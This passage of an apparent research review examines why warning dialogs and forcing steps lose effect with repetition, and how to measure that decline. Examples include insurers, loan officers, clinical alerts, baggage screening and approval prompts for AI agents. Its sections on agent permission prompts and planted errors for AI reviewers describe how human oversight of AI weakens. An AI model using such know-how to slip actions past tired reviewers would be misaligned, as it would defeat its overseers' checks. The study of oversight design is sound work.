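| Plain dialog | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Reveal, with a moving highlight | 64% | 34% | 56% |
| Swipe | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Type | 60% | 32% | 73% |

The yellow text worked well on people seeing it for the first time but made almost no difference to people who had seen it repeatedly. These repeat viewers had seen more dialogs than the people with attractors, because they could answer each one faster. But even when the researchers stopped after 22 dialogs, only 19% obeyed the new message, compared with 13% for the plain dialog. The effect of a striking look therefore seems to wear off much sooner than that of a required action, although the two experiments used different tasks.

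Bravo-Lillo and colleagues say that people shown attractors that delayed them were two to three times more likely to notice the new message. In the table, the rates for these attractors are four to five times the plain dialog's rate, except for the weakest, which combined the highlight with the swipe and reached about three times that rate.

Some of this advantage may come from irritation. The researchers acknowledge that someone who has to retype a line 22 times has a good reason to try "No" as soon as it becomes available. The test also lasted only minutes, during which the median swiping time fell from 37 seconds for the first dialog to under five. The effort an attractor requires therefore falls with practice, and its benefit might fall too.

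The typing result also shows that requiring an action does not always work. About a quarter of the people who had just typed out an instruction to press "No" went on to press "Yes". A few may have wanted to continue, as one participant did because the task was fun. Others evidently copied the words without taking in their meaning.

A forcing step could use the same method. If the insurer's AI recommends paying a claim because of a repair invoice, the software could make the handler type the invoice's date before accepting. The handler would have to look at the invoice, which moving the button does not require. But the handler might copy the date without noticing that the repair was done before the policy began.

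### Changing the question

A new question can make an old answer useless, so this kind of variation has the best chance against gaming. No one seems to have tested it directly by comparing how much wrong AI advice people accept over time when one group gets a fixed question and another gets a rotating or case-specific one. Kang's journaling tool for actors asked new questions every day, but Kang did not compare them with fixed ones.

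Rotating a few general questions is the simplest way to vary the prompt. The insurer might alternate between "What would change your mind?", "Which document matters most?" and three others. Handlers can still develop a stock answer to each question. If that happens after a handler has seen a question 50 times, then at 100 claims a week it would take half a week with one fixed question and two and a half weeks with five rotating ones. It would happen sooner if colleagues shared their answers.

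Rotation also means using the weaker questions part of the time. If one question works better than the rest, as the assumptions question did in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, replacing it four times out of five may lose more than the variety gains.

A case-specific question is harder to answer from habit. The nearest evidence is a survey in *Phishing User Guidance*, in which 489 people tried to spot phishing emails. Advice tailored to each email improved their accuracy more than general tips did, but tailored advice with occasional errors sometimes misled them. The survey did not test repeated use, and advice supplies information that a question would ask people to provide. Still, it suggests that specific content helps but does harm when it is wrong.

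### A fixed and a case-specific question about a loan

In an invented example, a person applies for a loan of $24,000 over four years. The bank does not allow debt payments to exceed 40% of income. The applicant already pays $1,250 a month on other debts, and the new loan would add $570, for a total of $1,820. The AI system puts monthly income at $5,200, calculates that payments would take 35% of it, and recommends approval. But $1,300 of that income is overtime, and the latest pay slips show that the overtime ended two months ago. Without it, income is $3,900 and payments would take 47%, so the bank should refuse.

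| | Fixed question | Question built from the case |
|---|---|---|
| What the software asks | "Why do you agree with this recommendation?" | "The income includes $1,300 of overtime. When did the applicant last receive it, and what share of income would payments take without it?" |
| Cheapest answer it accepts | "Income sufficient" | A month and a percentage |
| Does last week's answer fit? | Yes, for nearly every approval | Only by coincidence |
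| What the officer must open | Nothing | The pay slips |

An officer who answers the second question honestly will find the error. An officer could instead invent a month and percentage, but the bank could check both against the file. Passing that check would take nearly as much work as answering honestly, unless the officer had another AI system read the pay slips.

But the software has to identify what to ask about. If it can detect that the overtime is doubtful, it could recalculate the income itself or warn the officer. If the AI system that missed the problem also writes the question, the question may be about something else, such as the applicant's address. The officer could then check the address carefully and miss the overtime.

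Whether such a question beats a fixed one depends on how often it points to the real error. It catches more errors when

q × a + (1 − q) × b > f

where q is the share of wrong recommendations for which the question points to the real error, a is the chance that the officer catches the error in those cases, b is the chance of catching it when the question points elsewhere, and f is the chance of catching it with a fixed question. Suppose a is 80%, b is 20% and f is 40%. The case-specific question is then better if it points to the real error in more than a third of wrong recommendations. If the fixed question wears off until f is only 20%, the case-specific question is better even if it rarely points to the right place.

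That last comparison assumes that a and b stay the same, which nobody has tested. An officer who answers 200 questions about overtime and finds nothing wrong each time may start treating those questions as routine too. Even a sustained benefit would not prove that the officer was thinking more, because a question about the right pay slip is a strong hint, and much of the improvement could come from that.

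### Errors, delays and suspected fakes

Designers normally try to keep interfaces consistent from one screen to the next. *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* recommends this even for where the cursor appears. Deliberately moving the buttons breaks that rule, and it disrupts experienced users most because they have the most practice to unlearn.

At the rate Garaialde and colleagues measured, random button positions would delay someone who sees 100 prompts a week by only about 40 seconds over the week. Wrong clicks are a more serious concern, since errors tripled in their laboratory experiment, though not on people's own phones. An employer that moves the buttons to prevent careless approvals could therefore cause some accidental ones. Letting people undo a decision would limit the damage, and changing the question instead of moving the buttons avoids the problem.

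Attractors and compulsory waits take more time. Even with practice, the swipe added three or four seconds to each dialog. At 100 prompts a week, that is about six minutes, which may be worthwhile for a risky decision but not for one the user can easily reverse.

A changed prompt may also look like a fake. People learn what a genuine message from their browser or bank looks like, so unfamiliar wording or colors can be a sign of fraud. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues listed both among the possible reasons for suspecting that their installation dialog was not genuine. Some participants did suspect it, but excluding those participants made no noticeable difference to the results. Conversely, if a company's real prompts look different every day, its employees have less reason to suspect an attacker's imitation.

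A consistent look may not protect users much, because many people do not examine it. In an experiment by Sharek and colleagues, cited by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, most participants clicked "OK" on both real and fake warnings. The danger from fake warnings is probably greatest in web browsers and email, where strangers can put messages on the user's screen. It is smaller for a forcing step inside an insurer's software, and smaller still if the dialog's frame stays the same and only the question changes.

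### What products do

Few products seem to vary their warnings on purpose. Nine years after the first brain scan results, Desolda, Greco and Viganò (2024) wrote in *APOLLO* that they knew of no browser or email program whose phishing warnings changed their appearance to resist habituation. Some products do require an action tied to the text, as Guild Wars does when players delete a character.

Companies have more often removed the user's decision than redesigned the prompt. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues noted in 2013 that app stores were already making installation dialogs less common. Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check.

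Language models could make warnings much easier to vary. Desolda and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to detect phishing emails and explain what is suspicious about each. They argue that because the explanation depends on the email, the warning varies without anyone designing new versions. In their study, 20 people rated these explanations as more understandable, interesting and trustworthy than the standard warnings in three browsers. But the participants judged examples rather than dealing with the warnings day after day. Explanations written by the same model may also share a structure and tone, so people may learn to skim them.

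## Does showing the prompt less often keep people attentive?

People probably give each prompt more attention when they see fewer of them, but they catch more errors only if the remaining prompts appear where the AI is wrong. If a designer removes nine out of ten prompts at random, the extra attention is unlikely to make up for the errors that no longer come with a prompt.

### Why fewer prompts might each get more thought

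Two of the explanations for why attention fades predict that showing fewer prompts will help, but for different reasons. If habituation is the cause, attention partly recovers between prompts, so longer gaps should preserve more of it. If people ignore prompts because most are irrelevant, they will pay more attention only if a larger share of the prompts are relevant, regardless of how long the gaps are.

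The two accounts therefore predict different effects from showing the forcing step less often at random. Suppose the invented insurer shows it on one claim in ten, chosen at random. If the handlers' attention had faded, they should now look harder at each step. If they had reasonably decided the steps weren't worth the effort, they should carry on as before, because the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the chosen claims, although a handler short of time could now spend longer on each. If the insurer instead kept the same number of steps but moved them to riskier claims, only the second account would predict an improvement.

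Long gaps between alerts have not reliably kept people responding to them. Physicians who received an alert about a clinical trial roughly once every seven weeks still responded less as the months passed. The warfarin alert lost some of its effect even though each clinician triggered it only three or four times on average. Something other than habituation may have caused these declines, in which case spacing the alerts further apart would not have helped.

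### From one showing to nearly 200

*Harder to Ignore?* (2014), by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, tests repetition most directly. The team's 2013 experiment had tested attractors only after heavy repetition, so it could not show how far attention had fallen. The 2014 experiment added groups with light repetition.

The 2,567 people who finished did much the same task as in 2013, pressing "Yes" on one dialog after another until a line of text told them to press "No". Depending on the group, that line changed after one dialog, three dialogs, 20 dialogs or 150 seconds.

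These are the shares of people who pressed "No" the first time they could, worked out from the counts that Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, a doctoral thesis, gives for the experiment:

| | After 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 | After 150 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 47% | 40% | 21% | 7% |
| Yellow text on black | 51% | 46% | 14% | 12% |
| Moving highlight, then a delay | 83% | 80% | 60% | 44% |
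| Reveal | 77% | 79% | 55% | 56% |
| Swipe | 58% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| Type | 71% | 76% | 87% | 87% |

The groups in the last column had very different amounts of repetition. In 150 seconds, the typical person answered 192 dialogs with the plain version but only 24 when they had to retype the line.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe the fall for the plain dialog as threefold. This matches the odds of noticing the change, which fell from about 0.9 after one dialog to 0.27 after 20. The share of people who noticed fell by a little more than half over the same range, and after 150 seconds it was a seventh of its starting level.

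Only the two attractors that made people act on the text kept their effect with repetition. The swipe had less room to fall, because it started lower than the other attractors that blocked an immediate "Yes". The typing result improved with repetition, perhaps because people grew tired of retyping the line and were more eager to finish early. The two attractors that only made people wait lost much of their effect but still worked much better than the plain dialog. After 20 dialogs, 60% of people with the highlight and delay noticed the change, compared with 47% of people who had seen the plain dialog once. In this experiment, improving the dialog helped more than cutting the number of repetitions from 20 to one.

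Everyone answered the dialogs in one sitting, so the experiment shows what happens as people see a prompt more times, but not whether ten prompts a day are better than 100. The line had also never contained anything useful before it changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who stopped reading it had lost attention or had sensibly concluded that it wasn't worth reading.

### A replication in which the swipe faded

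Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, used the original software to repeat part of the experiment, with the plain dialog and the swipe. The share of participants who noticed the change fell from 28% after one plain dialog to 15% after 20, and from 55% to 37% with the swipe.

The swipe still worked much better than the plain dialog, but repetition now weakened it too, and the odds for both fell by about half. Busse and colleagues did not test typing, so the typing result comes only from the original experiment. They suggest that the population of online workers may have changed since then. Whatever the reason, a required action that kept its effect through 20 showings in one online experiment may not keep it through hundreds.

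### What a fall in overrides can hide

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by switching some off or by tiering them, which means interrupting clinicians only for the most serious ones and showing the rest as unobtrusive text. The share of alerts that clinicians override can then fall without any change in what they do, so a lower share doesn't by itself show that they are paying more attention.

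Suppose a hospital's software produces 100 alerts a day, ten of which deserve action. Clinicians act on five of those ten and override everything else, so the override rate is 95%. The hospital then removes 80 of the useless alerts. Clinicians still act on the same five, and the override rate drops to 75%. Clinicians benefit from 80 fewer interruptions a day, but patients are no safer. To show that attention improved, the hospital would have to find that clinicians now acted on more than five of the ten alerts that mattered.

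Alruwaili and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Slight and colleagues found that clinicians overrode a larger share of alerts where there were more of them. This could be because frequent alerts make clinicians less attentive, but places with more alerts may also have more useless ones. Shah and colleagues found that kidney-related alerts tailored to the patient's situation were associated with fewer inappropriate overrides than standard alerts. Inappropriate overrides are a better measure because they exclude justified ones. But tailored alerts may also be easier to understand or more convincing, so the improvement could have come from their content rather than from clinicians having more attention to spare.

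A high override rate is also a poor guide to which alerts to remove. In the Riyadh hospitals, most overrides were sound, but many overrides of drug allergy alerts were not. If a hospital switched off the alerts that physicians usually override, it could remove the ones they most need to read.

### A hundred prompts a day or ten

Whether showing fewer prompts helps depends on how many errors the remaining prompts cover and how carefully people read them. In an invented example, a reviewer receives 100 AI recommendations a day, and five are wrong. With a prompt on every recommendation, the reviewer catches 20% of the errors. With only ten prompts, the reviewer gives each one more time and attention and catches 60% of the errors in those ten recommendations, but the other 90 go through unchecked.

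| Prompts per day | Errors that come with a prompt | Share of those caught | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 10 chosen at random | 0.5 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 10 chosen by a weak risk score | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 10 chosen by a good risk score | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 10 chosen by a good risk score, but attention does not improve | 3 | 20% | 0.6 |

Ten random prompts catch fewer errors even though the reviewer is three times as likely to spot each one. Perfect attention would not rescue them, since the reviewer would still catch only half an error a day. The smaller number wins when

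s × k > m

where s is the share of all errors that still come with a prompt, k is the catch rate with few prompts and m is the catch rate with many. Here the ten prompts have to cover more than a third of the errors.

The prompts can cover a smaller share of the errors if people catch some without being prompted. If the reviewer would notice 10% of the errors that have no prompt, ten prompts do better once they cover more than a fifth of the errors. With an AI agent's permission prompts, people may catch almost none of the unprompted errors, because an action that needs no approval may be finished before anyone looks at it.

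The catch rates in Anthropic's experiment were about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts, lower than the invented 60% and 20%. Even if someone shown 100 prompts caught only 5% of the dangerous commands in them throughout, and someone shown ten prompts caught 17%, those ten prompts would have to include about 30% of the dangerous commands for the second person to do equally well.

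Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. A bank might reasonably keep the prompt only for loans above $100,000, even if it caught fewer mistakes overall, because those it did catch would be the expensive ones. Showing the prompt selectively like this requires a usable sign of risk. Loan size is easy to see, but when an AI system gives wrong answers with high confidence, there may be no sign of which cases to check.

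### When errors become rare

People who rarely see a problem may become worse at finding one, even when that is their only task. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

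The effect extends beyond students in laboratories to trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards, according to research cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Targets in these jobs are often rarer than in experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of targets well below 1% for both cancer screening and baggage checks.

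People may miss rare targets because they give up each search sooner when they seldom find anything, or because they need stronger evidence before deciding that something is a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches for rare and common targets and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering.

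Researchers have tried to remove the effect by making people wait before they answer, showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at, and splitting the image into two parts to be searched in turn. None of these removed it. The failure of the delay should concern designers of forcing steps, because a compulsory wait works on the same principle. Asking a second person to search has helped in some experiments but not in others.

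Showing fewer prompts does not necessarily reduce the share that contain an error, and that share is what matters here. In the example, 5% of the recommendations were wrong. Choosing ten prompts at random leaves the share at 5%, while choosing them with the good risk score raises it to 30%, which should make the reviewer more alert. Attention is at risk when software removes a larger share of the errors than of the prompts. An automated check that blocks every obviously harmful command and refers only puzzling ones to the user may leave that user approving a long series of harmless requests. Any bad ones would be rare and hard to recognize.

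Repetition and rarity often increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the main experiment by Busse and colleagues, participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some had to refuse about half of the messages in the test, and others only about three out of 41. The second group had also seen 20 acceptable messages beforehand, while the first had seen only one. With the plain dialog, the second group's rate of wrong clicks was 16 percentage points higher, but either difference could have caused this. When participants stood to lose a bonus of up to 50 cents for accepting the wrong message, their rate of wrong clicks was 12 to 14 percentage points lower.

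Research on visual search applies only partly to AI advice. A person looking for a gun in an X-ray image knows what a gun looks like, but a claims handler checking an AI's advice doesn't know what form its next mistake will take. The handler may also have other evidence to consult, while the person searching the X-ray has only the image. But both have to keep looking for something that is usually absent, and both can finish sooner by assuming it isn't there.

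### False threats in real suitcases

Airports compensate for the rarity of real threats by adding fictitious ones. Their software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to report it as if it were real. When the screener responds correctly, the software immediately reveals that the threat was fictitious. Many countries require airports to use these tests.

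The software also records each screener's results. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports under European rules, screeners who catch too few planted threats must stop work until they have had more training and taken a test. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats.

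That figure does not show that the plants help screeners find real weapons, which are too rare for airports to measure the effect easily. The best evidence of a benefit comes from laboratory searches. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among shapes resembling an L, and put a T in 10% of the images. For part of the session, they added 50 images with known targets to 250 ordinary ones and showed the students the answer after each added image. The students then found more of the targets in the ordinary images, with hardly any false alarms. Scattering the added images through the session worked about as well as presenting them in a block.

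In a later experiment with 32 people and an eye tracker, the detection rate rose from 68% without plants to 76% with them. With plants, people looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had met most often in the plants, so they were less likely to miss that target by never looking at it. They did not inspect more of each image before giving up. A final experiment suggested that plants work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that telling people the answer is not enough by itself.

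The benefit did not spread to other kinds of target. When 67 people searched for both a T and an O, and all the planted targets were the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. If the insurer planted only arithmetic mistakes, its handlers might get better at checking sums but still miss a forged receipt.

Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for missed targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Those bursts also increased false alarms, which in claims handling would mean rejecting more of the AI's good recommendations.

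### When people learn to spot the plants

Planted threats are not a fair substitute for real ones if they look different. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport, and the screeners judged that 34% had a visible fault or showed an unrealistic situation. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag. A gun might sit on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

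Of the images of loose items on a tray, 65% had a fault or showed an unrealistic situation, compared with 8% of images of bags. The screeners were looking for faults and had been shown what to look for, so they may notice fewer at work. But those who do notice could score well by searching for signs that an image was planted while paying less attention to everything else, and the airport could mistake their high scores for attentiveness.

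Real and planted threats can also differ in difficulty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions that baggage screeners have missed as many as 95% of threats. Screeners at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught most of the planted ones. These figures come from different settings and measure different things, but the gap is still a reason not to treat catching planted threats as proof that people would catch a real attack.

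An insurer could avoid some of these faults by using real claims. Its software could take a claim with a known correct answer, show the handler a wrong recommendation, and tell the handler it was wrong before the decision took effect. Nothing in the file would look artificial, but the wrong recommendations would still have to resemble the AI's actual mistakes, and the insurer would have to update them as those mistakes changed.

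Planted cases also take time to review. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted cases increased the number of images by a fifth. At that rate, a handler with 100 claims a week would get another 20, which would add half an hour of work if each took 90 seconds. Nobody has shown how few planted cases would be enough to keep a handler alert.

### Proposals for people who supervise AI agents

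*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) proposed similar methods for people who supervise AI agents. An employer would plant known errors in an agent's output, and a reviewer who missed them would take a break, move to other work or receive more training. Reviewers would also rotate regularly, either between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI.

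Mitchell and colleagues argue that planted errors and rotation keep working when a reviewer's judgment has weakened, because neither depends on the reviewer noticing the problem. This is an advantage over asking people to stay alert, but one missed planted error is weaker evidence of weakened judgment than it may seem. A reviewer who steadily catches six errors in ten will miss at least one of five planted errors 92% of the time, so a rule that required a break after any miss would send nearly all such reviewers on a break.

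Rotating reviewers could give their attention time to recover, and working without AI could preserve the skills they need to judge its output. Rotation would help less with reviewers who ignore prompts because most prompts don't matter, since that would still be true when they return to the task. Frequent rotation could also bring in reviewers who know too little about an agent's work to recognize a bad action.

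No one has tested the proposals with people supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results for surveillance or performance reviews, and that people may start aiming for a good score instead of careful oversight. Reviewers who fear for their jobs have a strong reason to learn what the planted cases look like and tell their colleagues.

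## How to measure whether a forcing step is wearing off

An employer can plant known errors in similar cases, give the cases to reviewers who have used the forcing step for different lengths of time, and compare how many errors each group catches over the same period. The employer needs this comparison to isolate the effect of repetition. A falling weekly count alone does not show that the step is wearing off, because many other things change over the same weeks.

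### Why a falling curve proves little

By week 20, the claims handlers at the invented insurer might catch fewer of the AI's errors, spend less time on each claim and write shorter reasons. Repetition of the step could cause all of this, but there are other possible causes:

- Week 20 falls in the storm season, and the handlers are tired.
- They have learned the task, so they need less time to reach the same judgment.
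- They have learned which recommendations the AI nearly always gets right, and they sensibly check those less.
- Some of the most careful handlers have left. If half of 40 handlers catch eight errors in ten and the other half catch four, the average is six. After ten of the careful ones leave, it is 5.3, although nobody has changed.
- The insurer has updated the AI, and the remaining errors are harder to spot.

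Practice can also hide a real decline in the step's benefit by improving people's performance on the task. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who never asked for AI help solved logic puzzles substantially faster by the end of the study.

*Habituation* (2023), a review of methods for studying habituation, similarly objects to measuring it only as a change over repeated presentations. It recommends giving everyone the same test, whatever they experienced beforehand.

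### Four effects instead of one curve

Wang and Baiocchi published a framework for this kind of comparison in July 2026. They define four effects of AI assistance by comparing people who see an algorithm's recommendations with people who don't. Applying the definitions to a forcing step requires adapting them, because everyone sees the AI's advice and only the step varies.

In an invented example, four groups reach their fiftieth case, and the AI's advice on it is wrong:

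| Group | First 49 cases | Fiftieth case | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (never) | No step | No step | 40% |
| F (first use) | No step | Step | 60% |
| A (always) | Step | Step | 48% |
| R (removed) | Step | No step | 35% |

All four groups have had the same amount of practice at the task. The four effects are differences between them:

| Effect | What it measures | Formula | Result |
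|---|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | The benefit to people who always have the step | A − N | +8 points |
| Immediate (δ) | The benefit on first use | F − N | +20 points |
| Habituation (Δ) | What earlier use adds to or takes from that benefit | A − F | −12 points |
| Skilling (λ) | What earlier use leaves behind once the step is gone | R − N | −5 points |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because F cancels out:

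δ + Δ = (F − N) + (A − F) = A − N = τ

In the example, the step's benefit falls by 12 points, from 20 to 8. The step still helps at the fiftieth use, but it has lost 60% of its initial benefit. An employer who compared only groups A and N would see the 8-point gain and might conclude that the step had always been weak.

The negative skilling effect means that people who lose the step do worse than people who never had it, as de Jong's conjecture about dependence predicts. Removing the step from long-term users would lower their accuracy by 13 points, from 48% to 35%, rather than by the 8 points that the global effect suggests. The loss might be temporary, since the comparison covers only the first case after removal.

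Wang and Baiocchi use the term "habituation effect" for any change that repeated exposure causes, so the loss of 12 points could come from habituation itself, but also from habit, gaming or a reasonable decision to stop thinking about each case. They recommend interviewing people to find out why their behavior changed.

A step might also have a negative immediate effect because it confuses people at first, but help once they have learned to use it. An employer who ran only a short trial would probably abandon such a step too early. For AI assistance with this pattern, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before people use it on actual decisions, or a simpler interface.

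### Separating repetition from other changes

Each effect can have a different value at each point in time. Wang and Baiocchi use this to divide a change in the global effect into two parts. Between the first case and the fiftieth, the change is

τ₅₀ − τ₁ = (δ₅₀ − δ₁) + Δ₅₀

Suppose the step's benefit falls from 30 points on the first case to 8 on the fiftieth, where the AI's errors are harder to spot. People who first use the step on the fiftieth case gain 20 points. Ten points of the 22-point fall therefore come from harder cases or some other change that also affects new users, and the other 12 come from repeated use.

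The employer also has to make these comparisons on cases where the AI is right. If the AI is wrong on 10% of cases, a gain of 8 percentage points on those cases raises overall accuracy by 0.8 points. If the step also makes people reject an extra 1% of the AI's correct recommendations, that lowers overall accuracy by 0.9 points, for a net loss of 0.1 points.

### A trial with staggered starts and stops

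To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design. It randomly assigns some people to have the assistance throughout and others never to have it. The rest start or stop at staggered times. For a forcing step tested over four periods, the design has eight groups:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Step | Step | Step | Step |
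| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Starts in period 2 | – | Step | Step | Step |
| Starts in period 3 | – | – | Step | Step |
| Starts in period 4 | – | – | – | Step |
| Stops in period 2 | Step | – | – | – |
| Stops in period 3 | Step | Step | – | – |
| Stops in period 4 | Step | Step | Step | – |

In period 3, for example, the people who start using the step are the first-time users, and those who stop then have just lost it. People who will stop in period 4 have had the step throughout so far, so they count with the "always" group, while people who will start in period 4 count with the "never" group.

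The design extends *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019), which separated the effect of a first exposure from the effect of repetition. The paper gave the example of a program that mailed American households a monthly report on their energy use. Households used less energy after the first report, but the effect shrank sharply after a few more. Wang and Baiocchi added the staggered stops, which are needed to measure the skilling effect.

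One experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) used a removal group to study AI assistance. Novices in this group diagnosed lung cancer with AI help on the first 15 of 30 cases and without it on the rest. Another group had no help at all. Comparing the two groups on the last 15 cases shows how the AI help affected diagnoses after it was removed.

That comparison requires random assignment. In the logic puzzle study, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The help may have held them back, but weaker solvers may also have been more likely to ask for it.

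### What the double wedge requires

Under Wang and Baiocchi's formula for dividing people among the groups in this design, about 83% of the people in a five-period trial contribute to the estimate of the global effect in the second period, but only 27% do in the fifth. A trial that compared only "always" with "never" would use everyone in every period, so it is the better choice for an employer who just wants to know whether the step still helps.

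A person can use the step for the first time only once, so measuring the habituation effect takes many participants. If each person contributed one case with wrong advice, a trial in the example would need about 270 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point loss. Detecting the 5-point skilling effect would take nearly 1,500 people in each group.

The length of the periods also matters, because Wang and Baiocchi assume that each person makes one decision per period. If the insurer used week-long periods, its "first-time" users would have completed the step 100 times by the end of their first week. It could instead plant a test case among the first few claims each time the step starts or stops, and do the same for the comparison groups.

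Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same and that people do not influence one another. Colleagues at the insurer might tell a new user that "papers in order" is an acceptable reason. The first-use group would then do worse than beginners who had not been told this, and the loss from repetition would look smaller than it is. Assigning whole offices to the groups would reduce this problem, but the insurer would need many offices. An AI system based on a language model is even harder to study this way, because its answers depend on what the user types and may adapt to that user over time.

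### Why randomizing case by case misleads

It would be simpler for the insurer to show the step on a random half of each handler's claims and compare the two halves, so that differences in skill between handlers don't affect the result. But the method fails if using the step on one claim changes how the handler treats the next.

In the example with the four groups, suppose using the step half as often has half the lasting effect. Handlers then get 54% of the wrong-advice cases right with the step and 37.5% without it. The trial would show a benefit of 16.5 points, about twice the 8-point benefit for people who have the step on every case.

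The measurement can also understate the step's benefit. The step might teach handlers to check claims more carefully in general, so that they get 50% right even when it does not appear. The measured benefit would then be only 4 points.

Raji and Liu (2025) make a similar argument about judges who see an algorithm's risk scores in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They compare two ways of showing scores to two judges on half of all cases. Each judge can see scores on half of their own cases, or one judge can see them on every case and the other on none.

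When judges disagree with a score, they might follow it 40% of the time if they see scores on half of their cases, and 60% of the time if they see scores on all of them. A trial that shows scores on half of each judge's cases would then find only two thirds of the effect that scores have when judges always see them. The trial would exaggerate the effect if judges follow scores less often as they see more "high risk" ones, because they can act on only a limited number.

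Raji and Liu also simulated such behavior with data from a real trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Changing how the scores were distributed among judges altered the estimated effect by up to tenfold for one group of defendants, but hardly at all for another. The simulation shows how large the error could be if judges behaved as assumed, but it doesn't show that they do.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a trial that found no sign of earlier help changing a judge's later decisions. Raji and Liu argue that its test could not detect the problem they describe. The judge saw scores only on even-numbered cases, so the share of cases with scores stayed at about half throughout, and any influence of that share would have been nearly constant.

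The double wedge avoids this error but gives noisier estimates, because it compares different people. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, people increasingly followed an algorithm as they saw more of its advice. The double wedge needed about 175 people to be more accurate overall than case-by-case randomization if earlier exposure had a strong influence, and about 3,700 if the influence was weak.

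Few trials address this problem. Wang and Baiocchi's review covered 274 trials, only 51 of which dealt with changing behavior. Of all 274, 52 randomized assistance decision by decision and two used staggered starts. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions, which a handler with 100 claims a week would pass on the second day. These counts are approximate because an AI tool did most of the screening and extracted the data, which one researcher then checked and corrected.

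### Tests that separate the explanations

The four effects show how much benefit repeated use has removed, but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. For clinical alerts, Ancker and colleagues suggest removing uninformative alerts or reducing the workload if clinicians are overloaded, but retiring or redesigning old alerts if clinicians have become desensitized to them.

An employer can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time for a random half of the long-term users and leaving the other half as they are. The accounts of why forcing steps fade predict different results. In the first four rows, the prediction is about the share of AI errors that people catch:

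| Test | Fading attention | Click-through habit | Reasonable neglect | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the look | Rises, then falls again | Little change if the buttons stay in place | No change | No change |
| Raise only the stakes | Little change | Little change, especially when people are in a hurry | Rises once people believe the stakes are higher | Rises if careless answers now cost them something |
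| Raise only the share of wrong advice | Little change at first | Little change at first | Rises once people know about it | No change if errors cost them nothing |
| Insert a rest from the step | Partly recovers, then falls faster | No recovery | No recovery | No recovery |
| Compare response quality with completion | Full completion; answers fit the case but miss changes in the question | Full completion; the same quick answer even where it does not fit | Full completion; better answers on cases that look risky | Full completion; the cheapest answers the software accepts |

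If some friction keeps working, as others argue, the habituation effect should be close to zero and there will be little to explain.

Real results will rarely match one column exactly, because several causes can affect the same person. The tests are also harder to keep separate than they appear in the table.

If people catch more errors after the look of a forcing step changes, tiredness did not cause the earlier decline. The question, the buttons and the accepted answers must stay the same, because changing them could also interrupt a habit or make a stock answer unusable.

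One test is to raise the stakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) provides a model. In the study, 114 people solved mazes with AI advice, earning a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. They followed wrong advice less often when the bonus was higher. This shows that overreliance can respond to incentives within a single session, but the participants had no forcing step and had not had months to form a habit.

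Higher stakes may also revive attention. In *Effects of interstimulus interval and significance on electrodermal and central measures*, significant stimuli drew larger skin responses than indifferent ones. An improvement after the stakes rise therefore doesn't prove that people had good reasons for neglecting the step. That explanation becomes more likely if changing only the step's appearance makes no difference.

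A lack of improvement is ambiguous too, because some people may not have understood or believed the change. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in earlier experiments on habit. Researchers had let people eat one food until they were full, then classed those who kept working for it as acting from habit, but some participants may have wanted the food for later.

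Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead, making a previously rewarded response lead to a loss. Most of the 107 students adjusted their responses, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who seemed to act from habit were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The insurer should therefore ask each handler to explain what happens after a wrong decision before interpreting that handler's results.

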